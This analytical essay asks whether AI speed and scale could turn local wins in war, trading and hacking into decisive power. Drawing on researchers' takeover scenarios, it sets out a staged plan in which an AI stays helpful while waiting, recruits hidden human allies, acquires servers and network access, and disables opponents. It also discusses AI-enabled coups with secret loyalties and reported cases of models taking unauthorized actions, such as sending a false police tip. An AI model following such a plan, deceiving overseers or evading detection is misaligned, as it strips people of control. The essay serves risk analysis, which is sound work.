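In September 2023, Azerbaijan took the remaining Armenian-held part of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day. Nearly all of the roughly 100,000 Armenians there fled, and their self-declared republic ceased to exist a few months later. The outcome has lasted. But the final attack was quick because Azerbaijan had already won a longer war in 2020 and blockaded the territory for months.

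In both wars the losing side had little time to recover and no ally prepared to step in. Limited aims also helped. The coalition in 1991 wanted Iraq out of Kuwait, and it stopped once it had achieved that in a 100-hour ground war. An actor seeking power over everyone would give every country it hadn't yet beaten a reason to resist.

### What AI-assisted targeting has achieved

Armed forces now use AI to find targets and recommend which ones to attack. This speeds up the observing and orienting stages of the decision cycle. Most of the figures are rough because they come from officials promoting their systems or from anonymous insiders.

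Israel provides the longest record. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. By his figures, the system was about 730 times as fast as the analysts.

A 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described another system called Lavender. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds approving a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although an internal check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve the entire list in about 206 hours. If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli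 military said Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack.

By the ceasefire of October 2025, the Gaza health ministry had counted more than 67,000 deaths. Israel had killed most of Hamas's senior leaders in Gaza, but Hamas still had armed men and controlled part of the territory. Negotiated exchanges freed most of the hostages who came home alive. The supply of targets had long since stopped limiting Israel's campaign, and producing more of them couldn't settle who would govern Gaza afterwards.

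The American system, Maven, saves staff as well as time. Emelia Probasco, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), found that an army unit using it in exercises matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported the same year that one targeting officer expected to approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Maven was less accurate than soldiers, who correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven and below 30% in snow. The system has changed since those tests.

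The United States used Maven on a much larger scale against Iran in 2026. American commanders said they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, starting on 28 February. The *Washington Post* reported that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. One strike that day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The *New York Times* reported that an early American inquiry blamed outdated information about the site. Nobody has shown publicly that AI selected the school, but a faster system using the same records would have made the same mistake sooner.

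The opening attack was remarkably well carried out and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son replaced him. When a ceasefire began in April, the same system of government was still in power and had disrupted much of the world's oil trade by restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

In Ukraine, AI has improved the last step, hitting the target. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 report that drones that steer themselves over the final stretch hit 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% under manual control, so a unit would need one or two drones per hit instead of six or seven. Yet the front moved very little in 2025, with Russia taking less than 1% of Ukraine's territory. Both sides were adopting the same methods, so neither kept a large advantage for long. Better drones also helped defenders by making it dangerous to gather troops for an attack.

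These campaigns show that armies can speed up targeting by a factor of ten or a hundred and still fall short of their war aims. Because people chose the aims and machines did part of the work, the campaigns leave open what a far more capable AI could do with control of the whole operation.

### Fighting at machine speed

Retired general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain used "hyperwar" in 2017 to describe fighting in which machines run almost the entire decision cycle, with little human involvement. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, the point at which battle moves too fast for people to follow. A country might hand control to machines without wanting to, because its human commanders could not keep up with a rival that did so first.

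Scharre's term "flash war" draws on the flash crash of 2010. Two countries' automated systems could respond to each other's moves, each following its instructions correctly, and start a war that neither government had chosen. No authority over both countries could pause the fighting or reverse the losses, as a stock exchange can when it pauses trading for five seconds and cancels absurd trades afterwards.

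No flash war has occurred, so the evidence is indirect. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game with human players can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

Real air defences show the risk of fast decisions on a smaller scale. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which can track and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British jet and an American one over Iraq, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile, and the crew had very little time to question the identification.

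Nuclear weapons make haste more dangerous. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a warning from experts convened by the research organisation RAND. If AI could sort through sensor data fast enough to find a country's hidden missiles, that country might fear losing them in a first strike and take drastic steps to protect them. It might do the same if it wrongly believed the AI could find them.

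In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning that five American missiles were on their way. He judged that a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported a false alarm. In Boyd's terms, he was right because of his orientation, and a system that launched faster would have been worse. Escalation therefore endangers the fast side too, because a war that destroys both countries gives neither any power.

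### Hiding from a faster enemy

Speed helps a side little if it can't find its enemy. Scharre expects AI to make armed forces harder to hide, because it can process huge amounts of data from drones, satellites and radar at once. If he is right, the faster side could find nearly all of its enemy's forces and strike them before they moved.

RAND researchers have argued the opposite. *Military Deception* (2019), a RAND commentary first published in War on the Rocks, proposed "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception automatically. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette and six RAND colleagues, developed the idea and advised the American military to use deception more.

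ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains how an AI might deceive an enemy. It would move decoys, send false radio traffic, time real movements for gaps in satellite coverage, and occasionally reveal a real unit so that the enemy couldn't dismiss everything as fake. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, depended on a few talented people, whereas an AI could run one continuously.

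The side hiding its weapons has the advantage if decoys are cheap and convincing. Suppose an army has 20 missile launchers and 180 decoys. An attacker who can't tell them apart needs about ten shots for each real launcher. If AI lets the attacker rule out 90% of the decoys, the number of shots falls to about two. If better decoys then cut the share ruled out to 50%, the number rises to between five and six. The result depends on which side improves faster, and a decoy usually costs much less than the missile that destroys it.

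Burdette and his colleagues also give a theoretical reason why finding targets is hard. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody has a method that solves it quickly in every case. This is a weak argument by itself, because approximate answers are often good enough to aim a missile. Their stronger argument is that an AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, however intelligent it is. For example, it can't find a tank hidden in a barn from satellite images that show only the barn.

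The Australian defence paper *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) predicts that AI will be excellent at finding objects in cluttered surroundings but easy to fool, so each side will use AI both to find objects and to fool the other side's AI.

The same RAND study argues that numbers can outweigh quality. It calculates that, under Lanchester's square law, 950 cheap drones would beat 300 jets that were each nine times as effective. An uncrewed fighter might cost less than a quarter as much as a crewed Chinese J-20, so the larger force could also be cheaper. The calculation assumes that all the drones can find the jets and fight them together, which an opponent good at hiding would try to prevent.

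Surprise attacks are still possible despite modern surveillance. In August 2024 Ukraine secretly gathered several brigades near one of the most closely watched borders in the world and invaded Russia's Kursk region. It took hundreds of square miles within weeks but lost nearly all of that land by the following spring.

Hiding successfully doesn't guarantee victory either. During NATO's air campaign against Serbia in 1999, the Serbian army used decoys and cover so well that, according to *Newsweek*, American investigators later found only 14 destroyed tanks, though commanders had claimed 120. Serbia still gave up control of Kosovo after 78 days, in part because NATO could keep bombing bridges and power stations, which Serbia couldn't hide.

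## How could many local wins become decisive power?

Fast machines have won games, trades, break-ins and battles, but no such win has given anyone control over everybody else. To go that far, an AI would have to use each win to help with the next. The argument that it could do so has five premises:

1. The AI has an execution advantage in many fields at once.
2. Its wins bring it money, access, computing power or people who depend on it.
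3. It reinvests these gains faster than its opponents can respond.
4. Adequate strategy is enough to direct the whole effort.
5. None of its early mistakes is fatal.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true, so modest doubts about each can add up. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 95% each, it would be about 77%.

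### Winning in many fields

The same AI model can be used in many fields, whereas a faster trading cable helps traders but not hackers. Programmers, spies and American officers choosing targets in Iran have all used Claude, for example. An improvement to one model can therefore give its user an advantage in all these fields at about the same time.

The number of copies could be very large. In a Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky supposes that training the first AI able to do any remote job takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The inputs are rough guesses about a system arriving around 2036, so the result is only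 an illustration.

However, an AI's edge may be smallest in the work of turning wins in one field into power in another. Turning trading profits into political influence, for example, requires persuading politicians and judging which of them will keep a promise. AI agents have done much better at writing code than at tasks that need judgement, and Cicero changed people's minds only half as often as other people did.

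### Turning wins into resources

A run of wins keeps growing only if each win provides the resources for more than one further win on average. If the average is 0.9, a run that starts with one win will total about ten, and at 0.99 it will total about a hundred. Above one, the run can keep growing until opponents respond or there is nothing left to win. Getting slightly better at turning wins into further wins could therefore matter more than getting much faster.

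The best evidence that local wins can be turned into greater power comes from cyber operations, where attackers have used stolen keys to run AI services for further attacks. Trading firms have earned far more than these attackers without gaining control of the markets. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky lists cyberattacks and persuasion as overrated risks and says his main concern is AI's ability to do research.

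People's dependence on an AI might give it more lasting power than money would. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some companies are much less careful. In July 2025, an update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". X briefly took it down, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. The episode shows that bad publicity doesn't always put users off, but asking a chatbot questions is very different from letting it run a power grid.

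In a discussion of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter suggested that an AI project might gain decisive power by controlling a well-chosen part of the world's economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, rather than most of it. That is probably true, but a company would still need a way to get control of those armies. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a billion-dollar project that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources.

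Christiano did allow for a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If AI research quickly became the world's most important resource, a company's share of the world's wealth could rise from 0.01% to 90%.

### Staying ahead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could pull ahead even if AI improved gradually. He believed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be worth as much as 30 years was then. A project could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that some project would become able to take over the world this way.

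He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose the world makes 30 important discoveries a year, and one project is 90 discoveries, or three years, ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, rivals can make those 90 discoveries in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would have to increase its lead to 900 discoveries, which is hard if most of what it knows comes from public research that its rivals also use.

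The correction greatly weakens the case for a gradual takeover by a small leader, but it matters less if one organisation makes a large share of the discoveries itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably have enough of an advantage.

There is some historical evidence for each side. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machines to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled designs and skills abroad. But the Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. An AI company has fewer secrets to guard than a whole economy, though rivals with equally good AI could rediscover many of them.

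### Choosing what to do with the wins

The plan for directing all this might be very simple. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, suggests that an AI's best strategy may be to "do absolutely nothing" for a long time. It would be helpful and honest while people gave it more responsibility and made it more capable. By the time it acted, it might already be writing most of the world's code.

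This plan takes little foresight because people do most of the work. But Karnofsky imagines the AI waiting until it is extremely capable, so the plan doesn't show that an AI with merely adequate strategy could gain decisive power.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post by benwr, argues that people worried about AI should focus on "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that act more effectively in the real world than the best groups of humans. This involves skills that world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have, such as predicting how people will behave, building coalitions, and adjusting plans over several years.

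The post is less opposed to the fourth premise than it seems. It says that existential risk from AI will begin no sooner than agents reach human-level strategic ability, and will probably follow soon afterwards. This leaves open the possibility that adequate strategy is enough. Its definition of strategic ability also includes an agent's resources. When a commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop would be harmless, the author replied that such an agent wouldn't count as strategically superhuman without the means to rival powerful human groups. By the same reasoning, an AI with ordinary plans but overwhelming speed and money might count.

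Real wars give a better reason to doubt that adequate strategy is enough. Germany in the Second World War and the United States in Iraq had capable planners and large advantages in execution, but still made strategic mistakes that their soldiers couldn't correct.

### Surviving early mistakes

An AI could keep copies of itself in many places, so losing one server wouldn't have to end its effort. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property for it, which would look like ordinary business. Once it had enough weapons and supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now.

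Until then, any ally could expose it. If it had 50 human allies, and each had a 2% chance of informing the authorities in a given year, the chance of all of them staying silent that year would be about 36%. Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down the few places with the most servers if the plan became obvious early. He also expects coordination between AIs at different companies to be a major obstacle. An AI that asked another company's system for help would have to be confident that the system wouldn't report the request.

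Investigators can be slow, though. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had attacked real systems in January 2026. That model was not trying to hide, so an AI that did try might go undetected for longer. But it would have to stay hidden the whole time, since investigators need to find it only once.

### An AI acting for itself

In the first version of the argument, an AI, or many cooperating copies of one, seeks power for its own ends. The outline below expands Karnofsky's account of how this might happen and separates the work that speed and numbers make easier from the strategic choices the AI would still have to make.

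| Stage | What speed and numbers help with | Strategic choice |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use millions of copies | Doing useful work cheaply and reliably | Whether to wait or act, and for how long |
| The AI earns money of its own | Trading, writing software, running many small businesses | How large it can grow before attracting attention |
| Human allies rent servers and buy property | Contacting and paying many people at once | Whom to trust, and how much to tell them |
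| It gains access to important networks | Testing passwords and searching stolen data | Whether to use its access or keep it secret |
| Some governments become suspicious | Monitoring and answering their moves | Whether to hide, bargain or fight, and which governments to divide |
| It disables its opponents | Attacking many targets at the same time | When to reveal itself, and what to leave working |
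| It holds on to power | Watching for resistance and repairing damage | Whom to put in charge, and what to offer them |

The AI makes only seven strategic choices here, compared with perhaps billions of smaller actions. If it had an 80% chance of making each choice well, it would have about a 21% chance of making all seven well. Its chance of success might be higher, since a poor choice about one business could be harmless. But a wrong choice about when to reveal itself would be very hard to undo.

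If the AI waited longer, it could skip some of these stages, because companies and governments would give it much of the access voluntarily. But in the meantime, its developer might replace it with a newer model that had different aims, or another AI might act first. Deciding when to stop waiting is therefore also a strategic choice, and perhaps the hardest one.

### The conquest of Mexico

Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* uses the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s to argue that an invader doesn't need godlike advantages. He describes conquest as a process of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. That would explain how local wins become decisive power, and the conquest of Mexico is a good test of the explanation.

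Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. Steel swords and disciplined tactics helped his men win battles against much larger forces. Yet Kokotajlo points out that many of Cortés's men exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They were also nearly destroyed several times.

Their weapons made the Spanish useful allies to the Aztecs' many enemies. Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted Aztec conquest, fought the Spanish before joining them. Cortés relied on Malintzin, an enslaved Indigenous woman who became his interpreter, to learn about these rivalries and negotiate.

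In May 1520, while Cortés was away from Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, one of his officers massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The city rose against the Spanish and drove them out at the end of June, killing hundreds. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, whose leaders considered an Aztec offer of friendship but kept their alliance with Cortés. If they had accepted the offer, the expedition would probably have ended there. The Spanish survived because the Tlaxcalans still found them useful, which speed could not have guaranteed.

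Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including its new ruler. By Kokotajlo's figure, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army when he besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), ranks disease and divisions among native peoples above Spanish weapons as causes of the conquest.

Better weapons and tactics mattered, but the Spanish could not have beaten the Aztec empire without allies. Choosing and keeping those allies took strategy, and Spanish strategy may have been more than adequate, because the Spanish had much more experience of dealing with unfamiliar peoples than the Aztecs did. The conquest therefore gives some support to the claim that an execution advantage can win when strategy is equal, but almost none to the claim that it can win when strategy is worse.

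Successful conquerors are also easier to remember than failed ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, led an expedition to Florida in 1528. About 300 men marched inland with him, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived.

The Portuguese conquests show that invaders didn't always need disease to win. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque captured several important ports around the Indian Ocean, where the local people weren't especially vulnerable to European diseases. The Portuguese naval advantage brought control of ports and sea routes but not decisive power, since the region's large inland states remained in place.

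An AI could ally with a human group that needs help against an enemy, as Cortés did with Tlaxcala. In the *Superintelligence 7* discussion, Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between groups of humans, with an AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. A country that was losing a war might well accept such help. But governments have had years of warning that an AI might betray its allies, while Tlaxcala couldn't have known what Spanish rule would become.

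### Disabling opponents or governing them

Disabling an opponent usually takes less strategy than governing one. An attacker soon learns whether an attempt to shut down a radar station worked, but a ruler has to keep people fed, working and reasonably obedient for years, and may not learn that a policy was a mistake until a rebellion starts.

The Spanish made conquered land easier to rule by leaving local rulers and systems of tribute in place. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk doubted that newly conquered land was worth the cost of holding it. Kokotajlo replied that empires would never have grown if ruling usually cost more than it brought in. Still, no empire has ever ruled the whole world, and he accepted that control becomes harder as an empire grows, because of distance, language and weaker loyalty.

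Under Pimpale's definition, the holder of a decisive advantage only has to keep its rivals' technology behind its own, and doesn't have to govern them. It might do this with a threat, provided that they couldn't retaliate.

It is very difficult to prevent countries with nuclear weapons from retaliating. If they had 20 missile submarines at sea and an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 20 would be about 36%. Pimpale notes that an attacker could also try to stop leaders from ordering a response, or protect itself from the damage. An AI with no cities to defend might be less deterred by the threat of retaliation than a government, but it would still need electricity, cooling and new chips.

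An AI couldn't simply disable everyone, because destroying the economy could destroy the AI too. It would need either its own robots and factories or people willing to keep theirs running. If it depended on people, it would have to govern them or at least bargain with them, which would take much more political skill than if it had its own robots and factories.

Undermining cooperation might be easier than destroying anything. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* gave the example of the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses, controls some police officers, and stops the rest of the police from working together effectively. The mafia has kept local power this way for generations, but it has never taken over Italy, and its methods depend on knowing whom to bribe or threaten.

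### When speed becomes strategy

A fast thinker can compare more plans before choosing one, so a large enough execution advantage might also produce better strategy. How much the strategy improves depends on how well the thinker can predict each plan's results.

Suppose the true values of the available plans follow a bell curve, and a planner chooses the plan with the best forecast. If forecasts have a correlation of ρ with the true values, the chosen plan will on average beat a typical one by

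ρ × *M*(*n*)

standard deviations, where *M*(*n*) is the average value of the best of *n* random plans. The gains are:

| Plans compared | Weak forecasts (ρ = 0.2) | Good forecasts (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 2.31 |

Comparing a thousand times as many plans makes the gain only 2.5 times as large. A slow planner who compares ten plans using good forecasts still does better than a fast one who compares 10,000 using weak forecasts. Speed therefore improves strategy, but with sharply diminishing returns, and it can't easily replace knowledge of how people will react.

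That knowledge often comes at human speed. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* points out that during a very fast cycle of AI research, an AI system would have to learn about people mostly without interacting with them. The paper still considers it implausible that this would keep the system from reaching superhuman strategic ability.

Running many copies of an AI may help where running it faster doesn't. A million copies could hold a million conversations in a day and quickly learn which arguments persuade people, but they couldn't learn in a day whether an alliance would last ten years.

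An AI with a very large execution advantage would probably plan at least slightly better than a competent organisation, even if it had no special talent for strategy. This makes it hard to test whether better execution alone, without better strategy, could give an AI decisive power. It also means evaluators can't safely assume that a very fast system's strategic ability will stay at the level it shows in a short test.

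### A small group using AI

In the second variant, people seek power and AI carries out most of the tasks. Coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey no one else. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a system before the army or government adopted it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

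This variant makes several of the five premises easier to meet. A president already has money, legal authority and an army, and wouldn't have to build them up from trading profits. People could also supply the strategy, as the operators did in the 2025 espionage campaign. In a related example, Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

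Davidson and colleagues also list strategic planning among the useful AI abilities, so they don't rely on execution alone. Control of one country isn't decisive power, because the new rulers would still face other governments, some with nuclear weapons and capable AI of their own.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that attempting such a coup would make it easy for an AI with different aims to seize power itself. The plotters would be giving the AI control of the operation and couldn't easily use other people to check it.

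### Many systems with nobody in charge

In the third variant, people lose control even though no AI or group planned to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American output for more than a century, and governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies. If AI did this work instead, companies and governments would have less reason to consider what people want.

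A company whose managers check every AI decision will execute more slowly than a rival whose managers don't, so it will have to reduce the checks or lose business. Companies that profit from AI can then spend some of those profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to reinforce one another, and believe people could permanently lose influence even while the economy grows.

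Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a similar process. AI would make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as raising company profits or reducing the number of reported crimes. Human judgement about what people really want would gradually count for less. Investors might become richer on paper while AI advisers manipulated them into thinking they had influence.

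He also describes a more sudden ending. Some AI systems might behave well while this helped them gain influence, then stop when a war or cyberattack gave them a better opportunity. If many failed together, people might be unable to recover. Military leaders could issue an order and find that their machines did not carry it out. The researcher Carl Shulman warned in a comment that readers might overlook the violence this could involve. He pointed out that the only armies that mattered by then would be robotic.

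In a discussion titled *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely danger was a world in which very few humans understood the most important fields, rather than a single AI scheming to outmanoeuvre people. In an interview with AXRP (2021), he said people might be unable to reverse this change because, by the time they wanted to, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that didn't want them to.

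This variant needs very little strategy. Each manager only has to decide that a machine does a particular job better than a person, and competition pushes other managers to do the same. But it may not give anyone decisive power. People could lose control of all the machines while the machines went on competing with one another, with none able to impose an outcome on the others.

The gradual accounts also depend on AI continuing to improve while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is a weakness if people's loss of power also damages the economy or government, because AI companies rely on both for electricity, chips and legal protection. A slow process would also give people many chances to change course, though Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically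 and militarily.

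## Can opponents take the advantage away?

The people an AI would have to beat can use AI too. Barak and Edelman argue that to take over, an AI would have to be more powerful than humanity equipped with all the tools available by then. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one made up entirely of AI. Both firms have similar AI below the chief executive, and Barak and Edelman expect an AI chief executive to add little because long-range planning has diminishing returns.

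Barak and Edelman aimed this argument at AI that wins by superior strategy, but it is a bigger problem for an AI that relies on execution. An AI with merely adequate strategy has no advantage left once its opponents are as fast and accurate as it is.

However, the same machines don't make the two firms equally fast. Suppose human decisions originally take up 10% of the first firm's time, and AI does everything else 100 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole firm becomes about nine times faster, while the all-AI firm becomes 100 times faster.

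The argument also works only if defenders get tools about as good as the attacker's, get them in time, put them to use, and can rely on them.

### How far behind are other models?

Most of the public evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are useful to defenders because no company can switch off a copy that someone else is running.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each major open model's lag as the number of days between its release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so open models' lag had grown to 93 days. Other major open models were between 71 and 175 days behind at launch.

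Other measures give a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can finish. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be a better guide to unfamiliar work, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

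If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as the follower can. Suppose each model also has a constant risk of failure per minute of work. On a task the leader completes half the time, the follower succeeds only about 22% of the time. On a task a tenth as long, the leader succeeds 93% of the time and the follower 86%. The lag therefore matters most for the longest operations. Mozilla similarly concludes that either kind of model can handle tasks under eight hours.

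These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. A three-month private lead on top of a four-month public one would make the leader's time horizon nearly four times as long as the follower's. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have also started giving models to selected partners first and slowing some releases. This could help defenders among the partners, but everyone else has to wait longer.

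However, if one company's AI became dangerous, a government could buy access to a competitor's instead of relying on open models. The leading companies' ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that their models are close in ability.

### When a small lead is enough

In some contests, the first side to act wins however narrow its lead, so a lead of four months, or even four minutes, can be as good as one of ten years. Examples include firms racing to trade at an out-of-date share price, and opponents racing to use a newly discovered software flaw or to destroy each other's aircraft on the ground.

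Rank matters when being slightly worse leaves an opening that the leader can use, which isn't the case in most work. A hospital doesn't need the best defensive AI in the world if the second-best closes the same security holes. But if the second-best finds only 95% of the flaws that the best attacker can find, it leaves 50 out of every 1,000 open to attack.

Leads also run out. Mozilla finds that the gap between open and closed models resets with every release cycle. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Both can be right, since each new ability soon spreads but the leaders usually have another that the rest still lack.

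An AI with a temporary lead would therefore have to turn it into something lasting within months. In the earlier betting example, a side with a slight edge that bet every 100 minutes needed a little over four months to take everything, which is about as long as the average lag. If it had bet once a week, its lead would have disappeared long before it took everything.

### Having tools and using them

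Defenders can write a fix and still be too late, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of this with GLM 5.3, an open model that is not among the leading models. The test used security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

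Many organisations are much slower to fix flaws than Firefox's developers. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a widely used piece of web software, released a fix for a serious flaw. Equifax, an American credit bureau, failed to install it on one system. Attackers got in that May and took data on more than 140 million people in the 76 days before they were noticed.

Better tools haven't removed this delay. Phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away access, rose from 7% of initial break-ins in 2025 to 23% in 2026, according to Microsoft findings reported by Coker. Microsoft was still urging organisations to adopt login checks that resist it.

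Defensive tools also have to be more reliable than an attacker's. An attacker can often ignore nine failed attempts and use the tenth. A defensive system that makes 10,000 decisions a day with 99.9% accuracy still makes ten mistakes, and each might let in an intruder or lock out a doctor.

### How quickly people notice

Cutting off an AI's access can defeat any execution advantage, because a program can't act on a system it can't reach, however fast or accurate it is. But people first have to notice that something is wrong.

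On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was running a test in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

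Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice. The AI agent in an earlier break-in ran one command every 10.5 seconds. At that pace, an agent could run about 590,000 commands in 72 days.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't notice the tip either until Anthropic told them about it. They then found it in the website's records, where a spam label had kept it from reaching investigators. A barrier already in place can limit the damage even when nobody knows an attack has happened.

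The case is weak evidence of how fast people would respond to an obvious emergency, because the tip did almost no harm and nobody was looking for it. But an AI trying to gain power through many small steps would probably want each step to look this unimportant.

Once Anthropic knew, it acted faster, shutting down the testing process responsible and, by 9 October, turning off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could show that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the cases the company had found as having minimal real-world impact. Without the live internet, however, tests reveal less about how a model behaves on real websites.

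Stopping development altogether would set a company back much further. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training and releases, but that "neither is stopping". A company with the average lead of four months over open models could lose all of it by stopping for four months while its competitors kept going.

### Rules that slow everyone down

A rule can take away the reward for being first, as batch auctions would in share trading. Banks can similarly hold a payment while someone checks it.

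In February 2016, hackers used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank to request 35 transfers, worth about $951 million, from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank made five, worth $101 million. It held up the rest, partly because a word in the requests happened to match a name on a sanctions list. Another bank then queried one of the five because of a misspelled word. The thieves got away with $81 million, less than a tenth of what they had tried to steal.

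Luck played a large part, but the delay also gave people time to ask questions. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to three extra working days if they suspect fraud. Honest customers sometimes have to wait too, and a few will miss a deadline.

A mandatory delay removes an advantage in latency. It does much less against accuracy or numbers, since an AI could send thousands of small, normal-looking payments and wait out the delay on each. Someone also has to impose and enforce the delay, which is difficult between countries.

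### Factories, power stations and clinical trials

Physical work slows a fast AI even if no opponent notices the AI. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until that December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time.

Factories can take even longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. An AI that needed new chips couldn't get them much sooner just by thinking faster, although it might find better uses for the chips it already had.

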